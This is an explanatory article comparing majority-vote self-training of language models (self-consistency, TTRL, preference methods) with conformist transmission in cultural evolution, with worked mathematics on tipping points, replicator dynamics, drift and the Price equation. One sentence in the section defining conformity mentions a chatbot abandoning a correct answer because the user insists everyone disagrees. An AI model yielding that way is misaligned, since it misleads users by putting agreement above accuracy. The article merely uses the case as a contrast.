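# Majority-vote training of language models as conformist transmission

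## What majority-vote training is and what conformist transmission means

Majority-vote training is a family of methods for improving a language model without an answer key. The model answers the same question many times, a program finds the most common answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. The methods date from 2022 and became a busy research area in 2025, mostly on mathematics problems, where final answers are short enough to compare and count.

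Conformist transmission is a term from the study of cultural evolution, which models how habits, beliefs and techniques spread through a population by learning. It means that learners adopt a common behavior more often than its frequency alone would predict. Majority-vote training appears similar at first, since both processes favor what is already common and then start the next round from the result.

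### One question, 64 samples

A language model generates text by drawing each token (a word or a piece of one) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different tries. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem in which a family orders one appetizer at $10 and four entrees at $20 each, and tips 20% of the total. The family spends $108, but one of the model responses printed in the paper omits the appetizer and gives $96.

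Suppose a model answers this question 64 times. In this invented example, 38 responses end in $108, 14 in $96, 7 in $106 (the tip worked out on the entrees alone) and 5 in $90 (no tip). A small program extracts the final answer from each response and ignores the reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this crudely, by prompting their models to finish with the words "The answer is" and taking the first number that followed. The program tallies the answers, and $108 wins with 38 of 64, just under 60%.

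Self-consistency, the procedure that Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced, ends here. The user receives $108, and the model is unchanged. The procedure rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. Most later work relies on the same hypothesis. The method also needs final answers from a fixed set, because otherwise a program cannot easily tell whether two responses agree.

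Majority-vote training goes one step further and uses the winner, $108, as a pseudo-label, an answer that counts as correct in training although nobody has checked it. Huang and colleagues place their work in the line of self-training, a method older than language models in which a classifier labels unlabeled data and then learns from its own labels. The tally does not depend on whether $108 is right. If the counts for $108 and $96 were swapped, the pseudo-label would be $96, with the same 38 votes, and training would proceed in the same way.

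A tally of 64 votes is also only an estimate of which answer the model would give most often over unlimited tries. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of voting error in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The first occurs when the winning answer in the sample isn't the model's most probable one, which becomes rarer with more votes. The other occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong, in which case more votes make that answer more likely to be chosen as the pseudo-label.

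### The TTRL loop

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number (the reward) for each try, and changes so that high-reward tries become more likely. When the system is a language model, training changes its policy, the probabilities with which it gives the various possible responses to a prompt, which for practical purposes is the model itself. The reward usually comes from outside the model, for instance from comparing its response with an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which replaces the answer key with a majority vote. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

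For each question the loop runs as follows.

1. The current model generates 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as pseudo-label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. To save computation, only 32 of the 64 go on to the next step.
4. An update nudges the model toward the responses that earned 1 and away from those that earned 0.
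5. The updated model generates new responses, and a new vote takes place.

Step 4 can use any of several algorithms. Zuo and colleagues mainly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the others in its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 19 of the 32 restaurant responses end in $108, the mean reward is 0.59, each $108 response scores about +0.83, and each of the other 13 scores about −1.21. A $106 response, one slip away from the right answer, scores the same as a $90 response. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this a central complaint, arguing that the vote reduces a whole distribution of answers to a yes-or-no label and discards the rest of the information. Once all 32 responses agree, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and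 the question no longer provides a training signal.

A "majority" vote here makes the most frequent answer the pseudo-label, even if that answer gets less than half the votes. Zuo and colleagues found that their untrained base model's most frequent answers made up only 16.6% of its predictions on AIME 2024, a demanding American high-school mathematics contest.

Because of step 5, the second vote counts the responses of a model that the first vote has already changed. This repeats for 10 passes over the questions in the paper's largest benchmark and 80 for AIME 2024, the smallest. Zuo and colleagues regard this feedback as a strength, since a model that improves will also produce better pseudo-labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop going wrong when a "false-popular" answer earns reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round.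 The two cases use the same algorithm and differ only in the answers' starting shares of the vote.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

Many reinforcement learning methods penalize the trained model for departing from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before training. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response from the trained model, divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Training maximizes expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

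In the restaurant question, if the reference model answers $108 with probability 0.6 and the trained model always does, the divergence over answers is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.05, while the expected reward rises by 0.4, so the penalty does very little to prevent the change.

Training recipes differ on whether they include a KL term, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, and on which reference model they use. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, write the GRPO objective with a KL term of strength β. Zuo and colleagues state the TTRL objective without one. Wang and colleagues (2026) include one with strength τ (they use β for something else), but their reference model at each step is the model from the previous step. This limits how far the model moves in one update, but not the total distance it moves over many updates.

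### Imitation and preference

Before TTRL, researchers had trained models on their own majority answers in two other ways, both still in use. The older way uses no rewards. In 2022 Huang and colleagues took a model with 540 billion parameters, drew 32 responses to each training question, kept those that reached the majority answer and discarded the rest. Of the three restaurant responses in the paper, this method keeps the two that reach $108 and discards the one that reaches $96. They then fine-tuned the model on the kept responses, adjusting it to make that text more probable. They presented each kept response in four formats, with and without worked examples in the prompt and with and without the reasoning, so that the model would not become tied to one style of question. The model's accuracy on a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with voting still used at the test, rose from 74.4%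 to 82.1%.

This procedure lowers the probability of a minority answer only indirectly. $96 becomes less likely because $108 becomes more likely and the probabilities must sum to one. The vote happens once, before training begins, so the pseudo-labels stay fixed as the model changes.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, train on pairs of responses instead. For each question, they take a response whose answer got the most votes as the winner and one whose answer got the fewest as the loser. They train with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, measuring both against a reference model. In the invented tally, the pair would be a $108 response and a $90 response, and the 14 votes for $96 would not be used.

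The method used by Prasad and colleagues relies less on narrow votes than TTRL does. On the mathematics benchmarks, it skips any question on which no answer gets at least half the votes. It weights each remaining pair by the margin between winner and loser, so 38 votes against 5 out of 64 gives a weight of 0.52. They ran two rounds, with a fresh vote (of 8 responses at first) in each. Each round made the models more consistent, and losing responses were already becoming hard to find, so they drew 8 extra responses at a higher temperature, which makes the draws more varied. This scarcity of minority answers matters a good deal for the comparison with culture.

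The vote takes place once in the imitation method, twice in the preference method and up to about eighty times per question in TTRL. The 2026 paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues combines the preference method with TTRL by using preference pairs inside the TTRL loop, with a new vote at every update.

### Conformist transmission

The cultural-evolution term "conformist transmission" goes back to a 1985 book by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, explain it by comparison with unbiased transmission, in which a learner copies a randomly chosen member of the population. If 60% of the population performs some behavior, the learner has a 60% chance of copying it, and with no other force at work, 60% of the next generation will perform it too. Copying one's mother is also unbiased, since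 on average it leaves the frequencies unchanged. Under conformist transmission, the share performing the behavior rises in one generation from 60% to, in their illustration, 65%. If nothing else intervenes, this continues, and the most common behavior quickly becomes the only one.

This is narrower than the everyday meaning of conformity. *Model 5*, a lesson in Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, uses a trait with a frequency of 70%. An unbiased learner adopts it with probability 0.7, and so joins the majority seven times in ten with no preference for majorities whatever. A conformist learner adopts it with a probability above 0.7. Merely observing that most newcomers end up doing what most people do is therefore no evidence of conformist transmission. One has to compare the rate of adoption with the frequency. In Boyd and Richerson's model a coefficient D sets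 the size of the excess, from 0 for an unbiased learner to 1 for a learner who always adopts the majority behavior among the people observed. (Their term for those people is "models". The tutorial calls them demonstrators, which is a mercy when language models are also under discussion.)

The definition also doesn't require social pressure or a wish to fit in. Conformist transmission is a relation between how common a variant currently is and how often learners adopt it, so the term can apply to a training procedure. A chatbot that abandons a correct answer because the user insists that everybody disagrees is conforming in the ordinary sense, but that is a reaction to a prompt.

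Henrich and Boyd expect conformist learning to evolve because a behavior's frequency carries information about whether the behavior is any good, since other people have been finding out for themselves what works. Self-consistency relies on a similar assumption, that an answer's frequency carries information about whether it is correct. Henrich and Boyd's model includes processes that support the assumption. After copying, each individual also learns from the environment, with some chance of error. Migration then mixes the groups, and natural selection favors those who acquired the better behavior. The basic TTRL loop includes copying but not learning from the environment, migration or natural selection.

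### Putting the two together

For the comparison, the population is the distribution of answers that one model gives to one prompt. The other terms follow from that choice.

| Cultural evolution | Majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Population | The distribution of answers one model gives to one prompt |
| Variant | An answer, such as $108 |
| Frequency of a variant | The answer's share, p |
| Demonstrators | The samples drawn for the vote |
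| Generation | One update |
| Individual learning | An external check, such as running code |

Each question has its own population, so a benchmark of 500 questions has 500 populations, and rewording a question creates another. The population is not a group of different models or the public that uses them. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) pools the votes from several wordings of a problem, which is somewhat like migration between human groups.

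Unbiased transmission also has a counterpart, which is training the model to imitate all 64 restaurant responses, right and wrong. $108 makes up 59% of those answers, so a model that fitted them perfectly would still give $108 59% of the time. Majority voting, as Huang and colleagues use it, would keep only the 38 responses that gave the majority answer, $108. A model that fitted those perfectly would give $108 100% of the time after a single generation.

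All 500 populations share the same set of weights, so an update meant for one question can change the answers to another. This has no good parallel in culture. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark raised scores on others. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) suspect that training on hard problems can also worsen the answers to easier ones.

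A far from exhaustive search found no paper that makes this comparison explicitly. The comparison is drawn from two separate literatures, and neither Henrich and Boyd nor Zuo and colleagues propose it. Several machine-learning papers come close. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, call majority voting "selection" and add a reward for novelty, which they call "variation", but they take both terms from evolutionary computation, which searches for solutions by imitating natural selection. Lin and colleagues write of the "extinction" of correct answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, group majority voting with other rewards that come from the model itself and argue that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution.

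The closest related work is a mathematical analysis in the Co-RL paper. Yang and colleagues reduce a question to two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and work out how GRPO changes each answer's share when the model's own vote supplies the reward. The model drifts toward whichever answer starts with a share above one half. *Model 5* also has its tipping point at one half.

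## The mathematics: a vote among samples as a conformist rule

The tipping point at one half follows from a short calculation. Suppose a question has only two answers, A with share p and B with share 1 − p. In Boyd and Richerson's model, each learner meets three random demonstrators and adopts A with a probability that depends on how many of them have it.

| Demonstrators with A | Chance of meeting them | Chance of adopting A |
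|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

When D is 0, the last column is just the fraction of demonstrators with A, so the learner in effect copies one of the three at random. A positive D moves some probability to whichever variant two of the three share. To get the share of A in the next generation, multiply the last two columns and add up the rows. The terms without D come to p, since unbiased copying leaves the share alone. The terms with D come to D·p(1 − p) times p − (1 − p). The result is

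p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which *Conformity in mate choice* treats as the standard model of conformist transmission. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when everybody already agrees, and 2p − 1 changes sign at one half, so A gains above that point and loses below it.

At D = 1 the learner always adopts what at least two of the three demonstrators do, and the formula shortens to p′ = 3p² − 2p³. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulate this as the "Rule of 3s". It is also self-consistency with three samples. From a share of 0.60 the rule gives 0.648, then 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972. From 0.40 it gives the mirror image: 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and 0.028. (Henrich and Boyd's illustration, a rise from 60% to 65% in one generation, is therefore about the strongest conformity that three demonstrators can produce.)

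### One vote for the whole population

The match is inexact because each learner in the cultural model holds a separate vote, and A's new share is the fraction of learners for whom most of the three demonstrators favored A. Majority-vote training holds one vote per question and applies the outcome to all of the model's probability. If A starts at 0.60, a model that fitted the winner perfectly would jump to 1 with probability 0.648 and to 0 with probability 0.352. The average is still 0.648, and a model that learned from thousands of separate three-sample votes on the question would end up near that value. Reinforcement learning is closer to the cultural model because each vote moves the shares only a little, and the luck of individual votes partly cancels over many updates.

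Drawing more samples raises the chance that the most probable answer wins the vote. The table gives the chance that A wins, with ties broken by a coin toss.

| Share of A | 3 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | above 0.999 |

With 64 samples the rule is almost a step function. The curve has a slope of about 6.4 at one half, compared with 1.5 for three samples and 1 for unbiased copying. No permitted value of D in the three-demonstrator formula makes the curve nearly this steep, since raising 0.60 to 0.95 would require a D of about 7. *Conformity in mate choice* raises the same objection to the formula on biological grounds: learners who see only three demonstrators cannot reliably tell a 55% majority from a 45% minority, while individuals in experiments can be surprisingly good at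 it.

The number of samples a vote needs depends on how far the most probable answer leads the next one. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), if the lead is Δ, about 2·ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples are enough for the vote to return the most probable answer with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% reliability, that is 150 samples at a lead of 0.20 (0.60 against 0.40) and nearly 2,400 at a lead of 0.05. The bound overestimates the number needed, since 64 samples already come very close to 95% at the larger lead. But the actual requirement also grows with the inverse square of the lead, so a 64-sample vote between close answers is far from reliable. More samples only make the vote more likely to return the most probable answer, which may be wrong, as *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also points out.

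With more than three demonstrators, how strongly a real learner conforms can also depend on the sample it sees. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2022) cites an experiment in which female fruit flies watched others mate with pink or green males. Flies that saw 60% of the others choose one color chose it more than 60% of the time, but flies that saw 83% choose it did so less than 83% of the time. The paper's model therefore allows a separate coefficient, positive or negative, for every possible composition of the sample. A majority vote, by contrast, always adopts the winner, whether the tally is 33 to 31 or 63 to 1.

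Biologists usually have to infer a conformist rule from the S-shaped curve it produces. Acerbi and colleagues found similar curves in simulated populations with no conformist bias, for instance when individuals simply preferred one variant. Denton and colleagues report a reply by Smaldino and others, whose simulations under different assumptions mostly removed the effect. This dispute hardly arises with majority-vote training, because the rule is written in the code.

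### More than two answers

Few questions put to a language model have only two possible answers. Denton and colleagues extend the three-demonstrator model to any number of variants. If two of the three demonstrators agree, the learner leans toward their variant as before, and if all three differ, the learner copies one at random. The share of answer i then becomes

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + D·pᵢ(pᵢ − Σpⱼ²).

Here Σpⱼ² is the sum of the squared shares of all the answers, which is also the probability that two random samples agree. An answer's share grows if it is above this number and shrinks if it is below. With two answers, the expression reduces to Boyd and Richerson's.

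Suppose three answers have shares 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The squares add up to 0.345, which is the threshold a share must exceed to grow. With D = 1, the next shares are about 0.422, 0.352 and 0.226. The leader gains despite being well short of half, and the runner-up gains slightly, both at the expense of the third answer. The threshold then rises to 0.353, so the runner-up starts to fall in the next generation. The leader passes one half in the fourth generation. In a vote among 64 samples instead of three, the leader would win from these starting shares about two times in three.

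This matters for any analysis that sorts answers into right and wrong, as Yang and colleagues do in their two-answer model. Suppose the answer with share 0.40 is correct and the other two answers are different mistakes. If the mistakes are lumped together, they have a share of 0.60, and the two-variant formula lowers the correct answer's share to 0.352. But the correct answer's share rises to 0.422 when the mistakes are counted separately, because they split the opposing vote. Denton and colleagues make a similar point that a model with only "new fertilizer" and "not the new fertilizer" cannot predict which of two older fertilizers will take over. The tipping point for votes among samples is therefore at one half only if the wrong answers all agree.

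Denton and colleagues prove that under purely conformist transmission, with any number of demonstrators, the variant that starts out most common ends up as the only one. Their proof covers values of D up to but not including 1, the extreme case of always adopting the majority. With three demonstrators, the result also holds at D = 1. The threshold is the sum of the squared shares, which is an average of the shares with each weighted by itself, so it cannot exceed the largest share. The most common answer's share therefore lies above the threshold in every generation, and because the formula preserves the order of the answers, no other answer overtakes it.

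If several variants tie for first place, they divide the population equally and stay tied. This holds only for an infinite population. In a batch of 64 samples, random variation will break the tie.

*Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* (Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato, 2017) uses a different conformity rule, in which a variant gains if its share exceeds 1/k, where k is the number of variants present. With shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, that rule would favor the 0.35 variant because its share is above one third, whereas a vote among three samples reduces its share to about 0.30. So "conformist" can refer to different rules when there are more than two variants, and majority voting matches the one that Denton and colleagues use.

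### The ideal reinforcement-learning update

TTRL rewards the answer that wins the vote rather than replacing all other answers with it outright. He et al. work out the ideal result of one update, which is the new model that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model.

The calculation is easier with shares than with whole responses. Let the winner have share p now and q afterwards. All responses with the same answer earn the same reward, so changing their proportions among themselves would add to the penalty and gain nothing. The same goes for the losing responses. That leaves only q to choose, and the quantity to maximize is

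q − β[q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

ln[q/(1 − q)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] + 1/β.

The ideal update multiplies the winner's odds by e^(1/β). Suppose the winner has a share of 0.40, or odds of 2 to 3. With β = 1, the factor is 2.718, so one update raises the odds to about 1.81 to 1 and the share to 0.644. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and one update raises the share to above 0.9999.

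Unlike most conformist rules, this one multiplies the winner's odds by the same factor whether its share was 0.40 or 0.90. The share affects only an answer's chance of winning the vote. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* instead raises the odds to a power f, so a large majority's odds grow by a larger factor than a slim majority's. With f = 2, a share of 0.60 becomes 0.69. Even weak conformity of this kind, with f = 1.1, eventually leaves the most common trait as the only one (fixation).

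In He and colleagues' calculation, the reference model is reset to the current model after every update. With β = 1 and the same answer winning each time, that answer's share rises from 0.40 to 0.644, 0.831 and 0.931 over three updates. If the reference stayed at the original model, the optimum would remain at 0.644 regardless of how long training continued. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyzes a fixed reference in a different setting, where an outside reward is sometimes wrong. Repeated updates there settle at a fixed point that is better than the reference model but worse than what clean rewards would give.

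### Does the majority answer have to reach 100%?

He and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for repeated votes and updates. It assumes that every vote has the same winner as the initial vote (majority stability) and, as stated in the main text, that the winner's share strictly increases at every step. Under these assumptions, the share converges to 1 at a geometric rate of e^(−1/β), and the final model is the original one restricted to responses that give the majority answer, in their original proportions.

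Strict increase is not enough for this. A share could go 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, halving its distance to 0.60 each time and never reaching it. The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal update. This rules out the counterexample, because at 0.60 with β = 1 the ideal next share is about 0.80, so the shrinking steps cover an ever smaller fraction of the distance.

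With the stronger assumption the result holds, although one inequality in the proof needs a repair. Write α for e^(1/β) and η for the fraction of the distance that an update covers. The remaining gap to 1 shrinks at each step by the factor

1 − η(α − 1)p / (1 + (α − 1)p).

The printed proof bounds this factor from above by its value at p = 1, but the factor is larger at every smaller p. With β = 1, η = 1 and p = 0.40, the gap falls from 0.60 to 0.356, whereas the printed bound would put it at 0.221 or less. Using the starting share instead of p = 1 fixes the proof. The share never drops below its starting value, so the factor stays below a constant smaller than 1, and the gap must shrink to zero.

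The advertised rate also holds only near the end of training, and only if every update goes all the way to the ideal. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the gap closes by about 6% per update at β = 1, rather than 63%. Training still ends at the same point, and on the four problems that He and colleagues tracked, majority answers that started with shares of roughly 7% to 15% ended above 98%.

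### When the runner-up wins

Majority stability is the harder assumption to accept. He et al. justify it by the law of large numbers. With enough samples, the vote returns the most probable answer, and the reward then increases that answer's lead over the others. They consider the majority reasonably stable even with the 8 samples they usually use.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate what happens when the samples are few and two answers start close together. The runner-up can win a few early votes by luck, take the lead, and then benefit from the same reinforcement that would have favored its rival. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up's chance of winning is the probability that a normally distributed random number exceeds the initial gap in scores. If the two scores start equal, that chance is one half.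 The spread of the random number is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a quarter halves the spread. In their example with ten options, two close leaders and 8 samples per vote, the runner-up wins 30% of simulated runs. In most runs, the lead changes for the last time long before any answer nears 100%.

In a neural network, all the answers depend on the same weights, so training that makes a trailing answer less likely can also lower the probability of one of the two leading answers more than the other. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. It moves the tipping point away from equal shares, so from some starting positions the second-place answer is more likely to win. Boyd and Richerson's formula does not include this effect.

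Hwang and colleagues trained small language models on multiple-choice questions selected to include both narrow and wide gaps. In sets of 64 questions that shared weights, the initially leading answer won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. A simulation they ran before training had predicted 67% for the shared sets. In the sets that they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 questions on which an answer reached 95% later changed its answer. The experiments used single-letter answers and no KL penalty, so the percentages may not carry over to long mathematical reasoning. The convergence theorem seems to describe well what happens once an answer dominates, but not to predict reliably which answer wins when the initial gap is narrow.

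### The replicator form

He and colleagues' update also allows a direct comparison with Boyd and Richerson's formula. None of the works cited here gives the derivation below in this form.

Return to two answers, and let M(p) be the probability that A wins the vote when its share is p. Let the step 1/β be small. If A wins, the logarithm of its odds rises by 1/β, and if B wins, it falls by 1/β. The average change is 1/β times M(p) − (1 − M(p)), or 2M(p) − 1. A small change in the log-odds changes the share by p(1 − p) times as much. Counting time in units of 1/β, the average motion is

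dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2M(p) − 1).

This is a case of the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

If a single separate sample decides the vote, A wins with probability p, so M(p) = p and the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is Boyd and Richerson's expression, and for small steps 1/β corresponds to D. The same expression results without a vote if the reward for an answer equals its share of the batch. EMPO, one of the methods in He and colleagues' survey, groups responses by meaning and gives each one a reward equal to the fraction of the batch in its group. The reward for A minus the reward for B is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

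A one-sample vote corresponds to three demonstrators because the training rule also involves three draws: the response that the update reinforces, another response for comparison, and the vote. The share of A changes only if the two responses differ, which introduces the factor p(1 − p), and the vote then favors one of them.

A 64-sample vote changes A's share in the same direction as the one-sample rule, but faster. At a share of 0.60, 2M(p) − 1 is about 0.90 instead of 0.20, so A gains about four and a half times as fast. In this respect TTRL is much more conformist than the standard cultural model, even though both have the same tipping point.

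For more than two answers, rewarding each answer with its share gives dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − Σpⱼ²), where the bracketed term is the same as in Denton and colleagues' formula. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study this equation as a model of self-consistency training and connect it with a coordination game that Josef Hofbauer analyzed in 1985, in which players earn a payoff for making the same choice. They prove that the initially most probable answer wins from almost every starting point. This remains true if training also pulls the model toward giving all answers equally often, provided the pull's strength is below one divided by the number of answers.

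A majority vote differs from an outside checker because its accuracy depends on how often the model is already right. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze GRPO with an imperfect outside checker, such as an incomplete set of tests for a computer program. They summarize the checker by J, the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If J is positive, training moves toward correct answers from any starting share above zero, and noise only slows it down. For a majority vote between one right and one wrong answer, J is on average 2M(p) − 1, where p is the share of the right answer and M(p) is the probability that it wins the vote. J is therefore positive when the model is usually right and negative when it is usually wrong. If the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, training with a mediocre outside checker can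 still improve its answers, whereas training on a vote will, on average, make them worse.

### What real gradient updates change

Replicator dynamics is an idealization that comes from taking the best possible KL-penalized step each time and letting the steps become very small. Actual training computes a gradient from a batch of samples and moves the network's weights some distance along it.

Rad and colleagues set out the main difference. Suppose that the model has a score z for A against B, equal to the log-odds. Under the replicator equation, z changes at a rate equal to the difference in reward. A plain gradient step changes z by p(1 − p) times that difference, since the gradient weights each answer by how often the model gives it. Converting the score back into a share brings in p(1 − p) once more, so for the vote

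dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²(2M(p) − 1).

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which partly undoes this. With two answers and a large batch, that deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5.

None of these factors changes the sign, so for two answers the tipping point remains at one half. But the plain gradient is slower than the replicator equation, by about 4 times at a share of 0.60 and about 21 times at 0.05. Training with plain gradients should therefore move slowly when the share is near 0 or 1, and fitting D to a real training curve would confuse the strength of conformity with the effect of the optimizer.

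With several answers, the extra factor can produce a conformist pattern without any vote. Rad and colleagues consider several correct solutions that all earn the same reward from an outside checker. Under the replicator equation, their relative shares would not change. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, each solution's relative share yᵢ changes at the rate yᵢ(yᵢ − Σyⱼ²), up to a positive factor, and the most common correct solution crowds out the rest. This is Denton and colleagues' conformist expression, but here it comes entirely from the way the gradient works.

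Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* for a simplified problem with several equally good options and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, chance reinforcement of one good option makes it more likely to be reinforced again, until the others are gone. With a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the good options keep their original proportions. A run that ends with a single answer is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the vote. A fair test would compare it with a run that uses the same optimizer but an answer key in place of the vote.

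### How sampling loses rare answers

The analysis so far describes the average change in each answer's share, under which a minority answer shrinks but never quite reaches zero. But batches are finite, and an answer with a 1% share is missing from a batch of 64 responses with probability 0.99^64, or about 53%. TTRL then trains on only 32 of the 64 responses, and about 72% of such subsets don't contain the answer.

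The effect of an answer's absence from the sample depends on the training method. In the unbiased case, where a model imitates all 64 responses perfectly, a missing answer drops to a share of zero, so the 1% answer has a 53% chance of vanishing in a single generation. Biologists call this loss drift. Over many generations, drift alone also leaves just one answer, but it doesn't favor the leader. An answer with a share of 0.40 has a 0.40 probability of being the one that remains. A conformist rule gives the leader a much better chance than that.

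In reinforcement learning, an answer's share doesn't drop to zero when it is absent from the batch. In the simple setting where each answer has its own score, Hwang and colleagues' update formula multiplies each answer's change in score by its count in the batch. An absent answer therefore keeps its score, but its share usually falls because the winner's score has gone up. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes a related feedback in diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in masked words. Only the sampled paths to an answer receive a direct push, so a path with a slight early advantage becomes more frequent and receives still more pushes.

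Rad and colleagues also compare the randomness of finite batches to genetic drift, and note that its typical size shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. They stress that an answer whose share falls to exactly zero cannot recover, since no reward can reinforce an answer that never appears. A network's output probabilities rarely reach exactly zero, but in practice a very small share may be nearly as hard to recover from.

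Under the ideal update with β = 1 and a winner that starts at 0.40, a rival answer with a share of 1% falls to 0.59%, 0.28%, 0.12% and 0.04% over four updates. The chance that a batch of 64 samples doesn't include it rises from 53% to 68%, 84%, 93% and 97%. After the fourth update, the rival appears in only about one batch in 36, where it loses the vote and receives a reward of 0. Real updates are smaller, so they take longer to reach this point.

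## The Price equation: is the change selection or transmission?

When a vote among three samples raises an answer's share from 0.60 to 0.648, the change could come from selection or transmission. Selection changes a population when some members leave more descendants than others, and transmission changes it when descendants differ systematically from their ancestors. In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into these two parts.

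To derive it, give each ancestor a number z for the trait of interest. Let w be its fitness, meaning its number of descendants divided by the average number, and let Δz be the average difference between its descendants and itself. The new population average is then the average of w(z + Δz), and the old one is the average of z. Since w averages 1, subtracting the old from the new gives

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

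The covariance is positive if members with a high z tend to leave more descendants. The other term averages the differences in z between descendants and their ancestors. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out that this average weights each ancestor by its fitness, so an ancestor with few descendants has little effect on the average.

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) illustrates the two terms with simulated singers. Each of 20 generations has 1,000 singers, every learner has five teachers from the previous generation, and the trait is a song's complexity, meaning how unpredictable it is. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who on average reproduce what they heard, so the covariance term accounts for the shift toward simple songs. In another, learners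 choose teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable, so the transmission term accounts for the whole change. In a third, singers with more complex songs attract the most learners, but forgetting has a larger effect than their popularity. Average complexity falls along almost the same curve in all three simulations.

### One vote, two answers

A child has two parents, while a learner can have any number of teachers, some more important than others. El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, adapt Price's equation to this situation. They give every pair of ancestor and learner a weight, and each learner's weights add up to one. An ancestor's cultural fitness, c, is the sum of its weights over all learners, so it measures influence on learners rather than number of children. In a population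 of constant size c averages 1, and the equation keeps its form:

Δz̄ = Cov(c, z) + E_c(Δz),

where E_c is an average weighted by c.

To apply this to the vote of three, let z be 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B, so that the average of z is A's share. Each learner consults three random members of a large population, 60% of whom hold A, and adopts the majority answer. The equation requires weights, which the voting rule does not determine.

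Suppose only the samples whose answer the learner adopts count as ancestors. In a 2–1 vote for A, the two A samples get a weight of ½ each and the B sample gets zero. A holders are 60% of the population and receive 64.8% of the total weight, so their fitness is 0.648/0.60, or 1.08. B's fitness is 0.352/0.40, or 0.88. With two variants, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in fitness, here 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048. Learners always have the same answer as their ancestors, so the transmission term is zero and the whole change is selection.

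Now suppose each sample consulted has a weight of ⅓, whether it won or lost. Learners consult at random, so A and B holders both have an average fitness of 1, and the covariance is zero. But the learners no longer match the average of their ancestors.

| Samples with A | Chance | Ancestors' average | Learner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.432 | ⅔ | 1 | +⅓ |
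| 1 | 0.288 | ⅓ | 0 | −⅓ |
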